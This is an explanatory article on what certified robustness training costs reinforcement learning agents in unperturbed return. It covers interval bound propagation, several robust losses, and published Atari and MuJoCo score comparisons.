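# What certified robustness costs reinforcement learning policies in unperturbed return

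## What is the clean-return cost of a certified policy?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and a change to the input too small for a person to notice can change the network's output completely. Certified training is one response to this weakness. It builds mathematical bounds into the training, so that a proof, and not just a test, can show that small changes to an observation leave the action unchanged. The clean-return cost is the reward an agent gives up for this guarantee when nothing disturbs its observations. Published results are mixed, with some certified agents earning less reward than their ordinary counterparts and others earning more.

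### Policies, returns and values

At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the policy π picks an action a, and the environment gives a reward r and moves to a new state. In the Atari game Pong, the state is roughly what is on the screen, the action moves the paddle, and the reward is +1 when the policy scores and −1 when its opponent does. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

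Theorists usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns one point per step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Training typically uses this discounted sum, but the scores in results tables are usually undiscounted totals per episode.

The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same expectation with the first action fixed to a. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. This works when there are a handful of actions. A robot joint can turn by any amount, so researchers use methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), where the network outputs the centre of a bell curve and the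 agent draws its action from that curve.

### An adversary that changes only the observation

The usual threat model comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). An adversary replaces the true state s with a false reading. The policy acts on that reading, but the environment continues from the true state. In the paper's example, an error in a car's GPS coordinates does not move the car, but may cause it to steer into a wall.

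An adversary with no limits could make any policy useless, so the model confines the false reading to a set of states near the true one. This set is nearly always an epsilon ball, meaning that each input value may change by at most ε, the perturbation budget. For Atari games, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the common choice is ε = 1/255, a single step of brightness. For robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the budget applies to normalized sensor readings and is commonly between 0.05 and 0.15. One step of brightness is enough to defeat an unprotected agent. The standard DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained won Pong 21–0 without an attack and lost 21–0 under attack.

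### From an interval of inputs to a proof

Proving that no perturbation in the ball changes the action requires reasoning about all of them at once. The method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used it to train large image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). IBP replaces each input number with an interval and computes the resulting intervals at every layer. A linear layer transforms the centres of the intervals as it would ordinary inputs, and multiplies their half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, acts on the two ends of the interval separately.

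An invented network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, one ReLU unit and two actions. The unit computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and outputs h = max(z, 0). The Q-value of "left" is 3h and that of "right" is always 0.5. With a budget of ε for each input, the interval for z has a half-width of 2ε + ε = 3ε.

| Quantity | No perturbation | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, before the ReLU | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
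| h, after the ReLU | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Q-value of "left" | 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0 to 3.3 |
| Q-value of "right" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is "left" certified? | | yes, since 0.6 > 0.5 | no, since 0 < 0.5 |

At ε = 0.1, the lowest possible Q-value for "left" is still higher than that for "right", so no perturbation within the budget can change the action. At ε = 0.2, the proof fails, and the policy is in fact vulnerable. An adversary can show the network 0.4 and 0.4, which reduces h to zero and makes the agent go right.

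The proof can also fail when there is no danger. Suppose the Q-value of "right" were 2h. At ε = 0.1 it would range from 0.4 to 1.6, which overlaps the range for "left", even though 3h is larger than 2h for every h in the interval. The proof fails because the interval method bounds each Q-value separately and doesn't account for both depending on the same h. Bounding the difference between the two outputs directly fixes this small case, and Gowal and colleagues do this at the last layer of their networks. The difference is h, which is at least 0.2, so "left" is certified. In deeper layers the bounds remain loose, and the looseness builds up. Convex relaxations, which replace each nonlinear unit with a convex region containing its behaviour, often give tighter bounds but take longer to compute. Zhang and colleagues combined IBP with a tighter relaxation because other researchers had found training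 on IBP alone unstable. The argument for plain IBP is that it takes only about as much computation as two passes through the network, and that a network trained on loose bounds changes during training until the bounds are fairly tight.

### The training loss

Certified training puts such bounds into the quantity that the training minimizes:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × robustness term

The ordinary loss is the one the algorithm would minimize without the robustness term. The coefficient λ is the robustness weight. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) counts it among the most important settings in robust training because it sets the balance between clean performance and robustness. Researchers normally try several values and keep one fixed throughout training. Some papers weight both terms instead. For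 example, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the ordinary loss by κ and the robustness term by 1 − κ, which is equivalent to λ = (1 − κ)/κ up to an overall scale. A κ of 0.8 corresponds to a λ of 0.25.

The robustness term varies between methods. For a DQN, Zhang and colleagues penalize the largest amount by which any other action's Q-value could exceed the preferred action's anywhere in the ball. Oikarinen and colleagues penalize overlap between the Q-value intervals and weight it by how much worse the other action is, reasoning that a switch between two equally good actions does no harm. They also require a margin of half the gap between the two Q-values. In the example above, the gap is 1.0 and the margin is 0.5. At ε = 0.2, the overlap plus margin is 0.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.0, which gives a penalty of 1.0. At ε =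 0.1, it is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.4, which gives a penalty of 0.4 even though the action is already certified.

One might expect a certified policy to have a lower clean return. A policy that takes the same action whatever it observes has a perfect certificate but, in most tasks, a very poor return. The robustness term pushes training toward such a policy, while the ordinary loss pushes against it.

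### What the certificate covers

Certifying a policy usually means proving that a perturbation will not change its action at a given step and state, which is a much weaker guarantee than one about return. The standard summary is the action certification rate, the share of time steps at which the chosen action provably cannot change. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) describes computing it by running the policy in the unperturbed environment, collecting the states it visits and counting those with a proof. With continuous actions, almost any perturbation moves the action a little, so the certificate instead gives an upper limit on how far the action can move.

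Zhang and colleagues explain why certified returns are rare. If every action in an episode has a certificate, the attacked episode is identical to the clean one and so is its return. They certified 100 percent of actions in Pong. But if n steps lack a certificate and m actions are possible at each, finding the worst episode means playing out m^n of them (the paper prints n^m, apparently a slip). In the game BankHeist they certified 98.4 percent of actions, which would leave 16 uncertified steps in an episode of 1,000. With only two possible actions at each of those steps, there are 65,536 episodes to play. One changed action can also lead the agent into states that the clean run never visited, where nobody has computed a certificate. The Pong result holds only for the starting conditions in the test, because the game begins at random and nobody can enumerate every beginning.

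Because of that last problem, Oikarinen and colleagues don't call their own method a "certified defense". They consider the phrase misleading because the method can't provide certificates for data it hasn't yet seen. They also found that the certification rate was a poor guide to the worst-case return. They instead estimate that return greedily, by taking the worst-looking action the bounds allow at every step and adding up the rewards. In the game RoadRunner, an agent trained by Zhang's method had certificates for 60 percent of its actions but a greedy worst-case score of zero. In Pong, agents with certification rates of 89 and 100 percent both had greedy worst-case scores of 21, the maximum.

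Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss in value under the worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest change that a perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities. In Andam and colleagues' corrected version, the constant is 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. With γ = 0.99, that is 20,000R, while the best and worst possible discounted returns differ by 200R. The bound is therefore informative only when the action probabilities change by less than 1 percent. The theorem gives a good reason to penalize changes in the policy, but it is hardly a usable guarantee. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) use "certified" for a bound of this type and acknowledge that it can be loose.

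Randomized smoothing, in which the agent acts on noisy copies of its observation, can provide lower bounds on the return itself. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) derived some of the first such bounds in *CROP*, but these guarantees apply to the noisy policy and have their own drawbacks.

### Training on bounds and training on attacks

Many robust agents are trained without a provable bound. The robustness term depends on the worst perturbation in the ball, which can be searched for instead of bounded. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from the true observation and takes small steps in the direction that hurts the agent most, staying inside the ball. It finds a bad perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. A provable bound may overestimate the harm from the worst perturbation, but it never underestimates it. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random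 starts failed to change a classifier's label for an image of an eight. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that changed the label to "two".

The clearest comparison in reinforcement learning is from Zhang and colleagues, who trained DQN agents on four Atari games with the same robustness term, solved once by PGD and once by convex relaxation. The action certification rate was zero in all four games for the PGD agents and ranged from 47.5 to 100 percent for the convex-relaxation agents. A rate of zero means that the bounds on that network are too loose to certify any action, but the actions may still be hard to change. The PGD agent in Pong, for example, kept its perfect score under attack.

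The literature often blurs this distinction. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) classifies the bound-based method of Oikarinen and colleagues as adversarial training, which usually means training on attacks. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, list Zhang's regularizers as empirical defenses, whether they are computed by relaxation or by search. Andam and colleagues divide the field by whether a method adds a term to the loss or trains on attacked episodes. This is a different distinction, because a method can compute the added term by search and provide no certificate.

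Training against attacks and training on convex bounds had very different effects on clean return in the MuJoCo task Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop. Zhang and colleagues report a clean return of 3,168 for standard PPO, which fell to 174 when the agent was attacked during half of its training steps. The certified agent, which they trained on convex bounds, reached 3,704. Certification therefore didn't reduce clean return in this experiment, but it would appear to reduce it sharply if the attacked agent were counted as certified.

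### Measuring the cost

Suppose a standard agent has a clean return of 1,000, and an agent trained with the same algorithm plus a robustness term has one of 900. The absolute clean-return cost is 1,000 − 900 = 100 points, and the relative cost is 100/1,000, or 10 percent. If the second agent had scored 1,050, the absolute cost would be −50 points, which is a gain.

If an adversary attacks both agents, their returns might drop to 100 for the standard agent and 850 for the certified agent. These are their attacked returns. The certified agent loses 50 points to the attack, separate from its clean-return cost of 100, which applies even without an attack. Pedley and colleagues distinguish the two by defining a clean regret and an attacked regret, both measured from the clean return of a comparison policy. With the standard agent as the comparison, the clean regret is the clean-return cost of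 100, the attacked regret is 1,000 − 850 = 150, and the difference is the 50 points lost to the attack.

Clean return is easier to measure than attacked return, which depends on the attacker. Andam and colleagues tested one robust agent on HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The agent earned 5,666 points when undisturbed, 401 against one type of learned attack and −89 against another. The researchers trained 2,328 attackers for each method and task, but even that many give only an upper estimate of the worst-case return.

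Relative costs can mislead because many tasks have an arbitrary zero. Pong scores run from −21 to +21. If a standard agent scores 21 and a certified one scores 0, the relative cost is 100 percent, which suggests the certified agent learned nothing, even though it wins as many points as it loses. Adding 21 to every score would leave the game unchanged but reduce the relative cost to 21/42, or 50 percent. Negative returns are a worse problem because they can make a loss look like a gain. In Reacher, where a robot arm moves its tip to a target, Zhang and colleagues report −4.37 for the standard agent and −5.24 for the one trained on convex bounds. The absolute cost is 0.87 points, but dividing by −4.37 gives a relative cost of about −20 percent.

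A common remedy is to rescale returns using two reference points. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of agents that learn with help from an existing controller, sets the controller's return to 0 and the best attainable return on each task to 1. Shifting or stretching the original scores doesn't change the difference between two agents on such a scale. That difference still depends on the reference points, so the loss in the task's original units is also worth reporting.

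## What does certified training do to scores in Atari games?

Researchers who train certified DQN agents usually report scores on the same four Atari games: Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. When nothing disturbs the screen, the certified agents score between 12 percent lower and 19 percent higher than a standard agent. The difference depends on the game and the exact form of the robustness term, and in RoadRunner also on whose measurement of the standard agent one uses.

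### The test bed

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical setup. The agent receives the screen as an 84-by-84 grayscale image and picks an action every fourth frame. At the usual budget, an adversary can change each of the image's 7,056 pixel values by up to 1/255. Zhang and colleagues' network has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and they trained it for 6 million steps.

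A standard DQN earns the maximum score of 21 in Pong. In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a road and earns a point for each crossing, and a standard DQN scores about 34. In BankHeist, the player drives through a maze, robbing banks and avoiding police, and a standard DQN scores about 1,300. In RoadRunner, a bird collects seeds along a desert road while a coyote chases it, and published average scores for a standard DQN range from 41,492 to 45,527. An attack reduces the standard DQN's score to zero or nearly zero in Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, so percentage losses are easier to interpret in those three games than in Pong.

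The games also differ in how many alternative actions a certificate has to rule out at each step. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), a more recent paper on certified agents that uses three of the four games, lists 3 available actions in Freeway, 6 in Pong and 18 in BankHeist. A certificate therefore has to rule out 2 alternatives in Freeway and 17 in BankHeist.

Li and colleagues clip every reward to between −1 and 1 during training, but their results tables give the full game score. Clipping makes no difference in Pong or Freeway, where each reward is a single point. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, one event can be worth much more than a point, so the agent learns to collect many rewards regardless of their size. A small change in score in those two games could therefore come from a different mix of rewards, with no change in the clipped total that the training maximizes.

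Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers chose these four games because they are easy for Q-learning agents. If so, the results may be weak evidence about harder games.

### Four robust losses

**SA-DQN.** Zhang and colleagues add a hinge term, which is a penalty that stops falling once a condition holds. Write a* for the action the network prefers on the true observation s, and ŝ for any observation in the ball around s. The term is

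max{ max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

where c is a small positive constant. The penalty stops falling only when the preferred action leads every other action by at least c everywhere in the ball. This could hurt clean return in states where two actions are almost equally good, because the term pushes the network to report a gap of c that doesn't exist. It would do so even with a budget of zero. The term also protects whichever action the network currently prefers, whether or not that action is the right one.

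**RADIAL-DQN.** The overlap penalty of Oikarinen and colleagues depends on the gap Q(s, a) − Q(s, y) between the action taken, a, and each other action y, or zero if that is negative. As a formula, it is

sum over y of gap × max{ 0, upper bound of Q(y) − lower bound of Q(a) + 0.5 × gap }

When the perturbation budget is zero, the bounds equal the Q-values and RADIAL-DQN's penalty is zero. The penalty is also small for near-ties. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 5.0 and 4.9, and a perturbation can change each by ±0.3. The overlap plus margin is 5.2 − 4.7 + 0.05 = 0.55, and multiplying by the gap of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.055. With c = 1, SA-DQN's hinge would start at 0.5 in the same state, and training would keep lowering it until it reached −1. If the intervals stayed the same width, the gap would have to grow from 0.1 to 1.6. RADIAL-DQN's penalty gives the most weight to overlap where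 the gap is large. It could reduce clean return there if loose bounds make the network less sensitive to details it needs.

**WocaR-DQN.** Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, object that earlier regularizers ignore where a wrong action leads. They give the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are safe when nothing interferes, but on the second a tiny deviation is fatal. Their method trains an additional network, W, to estimate the return under the worst attack. For a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, W learns to match

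r + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of W(s′, a′)

where A(s′) is the set of actions that some allowed perturbation could trigger. An ordinary DQN takes the maximum over all actions instead. In its general form, the method adds two terms to the ordinary loss. One favours actions with a high worst-case value. The other discourages changes of action, especially in states where the best and worst actions have very different Q-values. Clean return could fall because the agent becomes too cautious and takes a longer route to avoid a danger that exists only under attack. Convex relaxation can also include actions in A(s′) that no perturbation could really trigger, which makes the estimate more pessimistic still.

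**CAR-DQN.** Li and colleagues drop the separate robustness term. An ordinary DQN minimizes the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the Q-value it predicted and the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. CAR-DQN minimizes the largest such error in the ball:

max over ŝ of | r + γ max over a′ of Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |

Here Q̄ is a copy of the network that updates less often. The loss trains the network to give the same, correct Q-value for every perturbed version of an image, which makes it less likely to favour a wrong action. Li and colleagues also give more weight to the samples in each batch with the largest errors, but weighting them too heavily can reduce clean return. An agent trained on only the worst sample in each batch scored 25,160 in RoadRunner, about half the 49,500 it scored with a softer weighting.

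### The scores

The table combines two sets of measurements. Oikarinen and colleagues averaged each agent's score over 20 episodes, and Li and colleagues (2024) averaged over 50. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeat the 2024 results and add larger budgets in the extended version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. They report using the released SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents and training WocaR-DQN themselves. The attack is 10-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. "Attacks" means that training used PGD to search for the worst perturbation, and "bounds" means that it used provable bounds.

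| Game | Agent | Clean return, Oikarinen and colleagues | Clean return, Li and colleagues | Attacked return, Li and colleagues | Actions certified, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, attacks | | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| | CAR-DQN, attacks | | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, bounds | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| | RADIAL-DQN, bounds | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.8% |
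| | WocaR-DQN, bounds | | 21.0 | 21.0 | 97.9% |
| | CAR-DQN, bounds | | 21.0 | 21.0 | 98.6% |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 33.9 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, attacks | | 33.6 | 23.4 | 25.0% |
| | CAR-DQN, attacks | | 34.0 | 33.7 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, bounds | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| | RADIAL-DQN, bounds | 33.2 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 99.8% |
| | WocaR-DQN, bounds | | 30.8 | 31.0 | 99.2% |
| | CAR-DQN, bounds | | 33.2 | 33.2 | 98.1% |
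| BankHeist | Standard DQN | 1,325.5 | 1,317.2 | 22.2 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, attacks | | 1,248.8 | 965.8 | 0% |
| | CAR-DQN, attacks | | 1,307.0 | 1,243.2 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, bounds | 1,237.6 | 1,236.0 | 1,232.2 | 99.1% |
| | RADIAL-DQN, bounds | 1,349.5 | 1,341.8 | 1,341.8 | 98.2% |
| | WocaR-DQN, bounds | | 1,315.0 | 1,312.0 | 98.7% |
| | CAR-DQN, bounds | | 1,349.6 | 1,347.6 | 97.4% |
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 43,390 | 41,492 | 0 | 0% |
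| | SA-DQN, attacks | | 33,380 | 20,482 | 0% |
| | CAR-DQN, attacks | | 49,700 | 43,286 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN, bounds | 45,870 | 46,372 | 44,960 | 81.9% |
| | RADIAL-DQN, bounds | 44,495 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 99.4% |
| | WocaR-DQN, bounds | | 43,686 | 45,636 | 95.6% |
| | CAR-DQN, bounds | | 49,398 | 49,456 | 76.0% |

In a few rows, the attacked return is higher than the clean one. Oikarinen and colleagues saw the same effect and explain that this PGD attack is designed only to change the agent's action, not to lower its reward. If the agent's original choice wasn't the best, changing it can help. A better attacker does more damage. In BankHeist, with a budget of 3/255, Liang and colleagues report that SA-DQN earned 1,176 under PGD but only 489 against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

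Certification rates also vary between papers. For SA-DQN trained on bounds, the rate in RoadRunner is 47.5 percent in Zhang and colleagues' paper, 60.2 percent in Oikarinen and colleagues' paper, and 81.9 percent in the table above.

### Pong and Freeway

Every agent in the table has a perfect clean score of 21 in Pong, which rules out serious damage to the policy but not slight damage. Scores in Pong do drop under some other training methods. Zhang and colleagues also trained a DQN with attacks on half of its frames and no robustness term, and its clean score dropped to 10.1. RS-DQN, an earlier method that uses provable bounds, scored 19.7. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) tests networks with a built-in cap on how fast the output can change with the input, and setting the cap too low also reduced the clean score in Pong.

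Losses are most consistent in Freeway, where all four agents trained on bounds make fewer crossings than the standard agent. Li and colleagues measured losses of 11.5 percent for SA-DQN, 9.1 percent for WocaR-DQN, 2.4 percent for RADIAL-DQN and 2.1 percent for CAR-DQN. In their own tests, Liang and colleagues found a similar loss of 8.2 percent for WocaR-DQN (31.2 crossings against 34.0).

The guarantee doesn't seem to explain SA-DQN's loss. In Freeway, RADIAL-DQN certifies 99.8 percent of its actions, nearly matching SA-DQN's 100 percent, and makes three more crossings per game. SA-DQN's fixed margin is a plausible cause, since it distorts near-ties that RADIAL-DQN mostly preserves, but the scores can't establish this. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* reports that SortRL, which is also certified, earns a higher clean return in Freeway than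 the standard agent. SortRL limits the network's sensitivity through its architecture and certifies more than 99.6 percent of actions in various tasks.

### BankHeist and RoadRunner

In BankHeist, some methods lower the unperturbed score and others raise it. Oikarinen and colleagues report that SA-DQN scores 6.6 percent lower than the standard agent and RADIAL-DQN 1.8 percent higher. Li and colleagues find almost the same, a loss of 6.2 percent and a gain of 1.9 percent. They also report that CAR-DQN trained on bounds gains 2.5 percent and that WocaR-DQN roughly matches the standard agent.

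The two groups' results may agree closely only because both tested the same released agents. In BankHeist, Liang and colleagues report scores of 1,178 for RADIAL-DQN and 1,220 for WocaR-DQN, which are 9.9 and 6.7 percent below the standard agent's 1,308. Depending on the paper, RADIAL-DQN therefore either lowers the clean return in this game by about a tenth or slightly raises it.

BankHeist is also the only game where clean return falls steadily as the certification rate rises. Among the four agents trained on bounds, CAR-DQN has the lowest rate and the highest score. The rate then rises and the score falls from RADIAL-DQN to WocaR-DQN to SA-DQN. RADIAL-DQN breaks this pattern in Freeway. In RoadRunner, it has by far the highest certification rate and scores almost the same as SA-DQN. With four agents per game, the BankHeist ordering could easily be due to chance.

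RoadRunner looks at first like good news for certified training, because most certified agents in the table outscore the standard one. Much of that apparent gain depends on the standard agent's score:

| | Liang and colleagues | Oikarinen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 45,527 | 43,390 | 41,492 |
| SA-DQN | 44,638 | 45,870 | 46,372 |
| Change in clean return | −2.0% | +5.7% | +11.8% |

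SA-DQN's score varies by about 1,700 points between the papers, and the standard agent's by about 4,000. Scores also vary a lot between episodes. The 2,480-point difference that Oikarinen and colleagues report is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it is weak evidence of any gain.

CAR-DQN's gain is too large to dismiss in this way. It scores 49,700 when trained on attacks and 49,398 when trained on bounds, 20 and 19 percent above the standard agent. However, it also trained for 4.5 million additional steps. The 20 percent gain is about six standard errors, but those errors cover only variation between episodes, not between training runs.

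Robustness may not be the whole reason for this gain. Li and colleagues also trained CAR-DQN on bounds with equal weight on every sample. This version scored 40,890 in RoadRunner, while a DQN with the ordinary loss scored 43,795 in another of their experiments. It also did worse than the ordinary DQN in Freeway, at 31.5 against 33.9, and matched it in BankHeist. CAR-DQN's advantage appears only when the loss concentrates on the samples with large errors. This weighting might help a standard agent too, and training one with it but without perturbations would separate the effect of the weighting from that of robustness.

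Results are also mixed with A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy directly and runs many copies of the game in parallel. When Oikarinen and colleagues applied their loss to A3C, clean return in BankHeist fell 6.5 percent, from 1,109 to 1,036.5, though it rose in the same game with DQN. In RoadRunner, clean return rose 1.2 percent, well within the noise. They left out Freeway because A3C didn't learn it.

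### Provable bounds and attacks within one method

Training on provable bounds might reduce clean return more than training on attacks does, because loose bounds make an agent guard against perturbations that may not exist.

SA-DQN allows a direct comparison because Zhang and colleagues trained it both on bounds and on attacks. The RoadRunner results clearly contradict the expectation. Li and colleagues measured an unperturbed score of 46,372 for the agent trained on bounds and 33,380 for the one trained on attacks, the latter 20 percent below the standard agent's score. Zhang and colleagues originally reported 44,638 and 34,032. The agent trained on bounds also scores higher under attack, with 44,960 against 20,482.

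In Freeway, training SA-DQN on bounds instead of attacks lowers its clean score but raises its score under attack. The version trained on attacks makes 33.6 crossings when unperturbed, almost as many as the standard agent, but only 23.4 under attack. The version trained on bounds makes 30.0 in both cases. In BankHeist, the version trained on attacks has a clean score only 1 percent higher than the version trained on bounds.

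The choice between training on attacks and training on bounds matters less for CAR-DQN. Training on attacks gives 0.8 more crossings in Freeway, training on bounds gives 43 more points in BankHeist, and the RoadRunner scores differ by no more than noise. Across the two methods, using provable bounds does not consistently lower scores.

Attacking the agent during training, with no robustness term, lowered unperturbed scores more than either approach did. The DQN that Zhang and colleagues attacked on half of its frames during training made 25.4 crossings in Freeway and scored 1,126 in BankHeist and 22,944 in RoadRunner. It still earned almost nothing under attack in any of these games.

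### Clean return during robust training

Li and colleagues (2024) plotted clean return throughout robust training, using five random seeds, which shows whether the agent was better earlier in training, as a final score can't. They took a standard agent already trained for 6 million steps and trained it robustly for another 4.5 million. The perturbation budget rose gradually from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million robust training steps, then stayed fixed.

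CAR-DQN quickly reached its best clean return and held it in all four games. Clean return declined noticeably for SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN in BankHeist and for RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner. Li and colleagues attribute the declines to the robustness terms, which they say conflict with the ordinary loss and lead the agent to learn worse actions. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the perturbation budget was growing for most of the run, but long runs of ordinary training can also drift. Training a standard agent for the same additional steps would show how much of the decline the robustness terms caused.

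An agent can outscore the standard one in the table and still have lost some clean return during training. In RoadRunner, for example, the released RADIAL-DQN agent scores higher than the standard agent, but the training curve for the same method and game slopes downward.

In BankHeist, the attacked returns of SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN also tended to fall. They would have risen if the methods had simply traded clean return for robustness, so at least some of the loss in clean return in that game came without any added protection from the attack.

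## What does it do to return in continuous-control tasks?

Results from simulated robots vary more than those from Atari games. Among agents trained on provable bounds, published changes in clean return range from a 45 percent loss to a 143 percent gain. Both extremes come from Walker2d, where a two-legged robot learns to walk. Losses are most consistent on HalfCheetah, where every bound-trained agent in the comparisons below had a lower clean return than its standard counterpart.

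### The robots and their budgets

In the MuJoCo tasks, the policy receives sensor readings, such as joint angles and speeds, and sends a command to each motor. Hopper has 11 readings and 3 motors, Walker2d and HalfCheetah each have 17 readings and 6 motors, the four-legged Ant has 111 readings and 8 motors, and Humanoid has 376 readings. All five robots earn reward mainly by moving forward. In Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, the robot also earns a bonus for every step it stays upright, and a fall ends the episode. HalfCheetah has neither rule. Zhang and colleagues also use two simpler tasks: InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole, and Reacher.

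The readings come in different units, so researchers rescale them before applying the budget. In some of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues divide each reading by its standard deviation over the states that a standard agent visits. If a knee's speed has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second, a budget of 0.075 allows an error of 0.15 radians per second. The usual budgets are 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. Some are much larger, such as in Reacher, where Zhang and colleagues let the adversary shift every reading by 1.5 standard deviations.

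### Penalizing a change of action

For continuous actions, the robustness term penalizes the size of the change in action. In SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues add this penalty for each state s, where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and spread of the bell curve from which PPO draws the command for motor j:

½ × max over ŝ of the sum over motors j of [(μⱼ(ŝ) − μⱼ(s)) / σⱼ]²

The penalty is the largest change in the policy's action distribution that a perturbation in the ball can cause, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a robot has one motor, and the policy's command to it has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If perturbations can move the mean anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the largest shift is 0.15, or 0.75 standard deviations, so the penalty is ½ × 0.75² ≈ 0.28.

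SA-DDPG applies the same idea to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose policy outputs a deterministic action. Its penalty is proportional to the largest distance between the policy's action for s and its action for any ŝ in the ball.

Both penalties discourage changes of action regardless of their effect on the reward. This could reduce clean return on a robot that must respond sharply to a small change in its sensor readings, for example when a foot touches the ground.

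RADIAL-PPO, from Oikarinen and colleagues, takes the reward into account. Ordinary PPO maximizes the average of

min{ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − η, 1 + η) × A}

where A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average. The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping ρ to within η of 1 discourages large updates. RADIAL-PPO adds a second copy of this objective with the new policy's probability replaced by its worst case over the ball. For a good action (A ≥ 0) it uses the lowest probability that the bounds allow, and for a bad action the highest.

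Suppose the policy in the example above chose the command 0.5. If that turned out well, RADIAL-PPO places the mean at 0.3, as far from 0.5 as the bounds allow, which lowers the probability density of 0.5 to 61 percent of its peak. If it turned out badly, RADIAL-PPO places the mean at 0.5, where the density is highest. The worst-case ratio is multiplied by A, which is close to zero when the choice of action made little difference, so a wide interval then adds little to the loss.

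### Clean return with SA-PPO and SA-DDPG

Zhang and colleagues trained agents twice with each penalty, computing the maximum once by convex relaxation and once by a search called Langevin sampling. Only the agents trained with convex relaxation have certificates. The table gives mean clean returns and standard deviations over 50 episodes.

| Algorithm and task | Standard | Convex relaxation | Langevin sampling |
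|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 ± 542 | 3,704 ± 2 | 3,523 ± 329 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 ± 38 | 4,487 ± 61 | 4,912 ± 189 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 ± 1,074 | 6,401 ± 157 | 6,624 ± 26 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 ± 850 | 2,254 ± 430 | 2,186 ± 534 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 ± 762 | 3,128 ± 453 | 3,068 ± 223 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 ± 1,418 | 4,540 ± 1,562 | 3,318 ± 680 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
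| DDPG, Reacher | −4.37 ± 1.54 | −5.24 ± 2.06 | −5.38 ± 1.74 |

With PPO, the certified agent (SA-PPO) gains 17 percent in return on Hopper and 21 percent on Humanoid, and loses 3 percent on Walker2d. These figures describe single agents, and PPO's results vary a lot between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents for each method. The gain on Humanoid held up across these runs. For Hopper and Walker2d, they report only that SA-PPO has almost no drop in performance, which is a much weaker claim than the 17 percent gain on Hopper.

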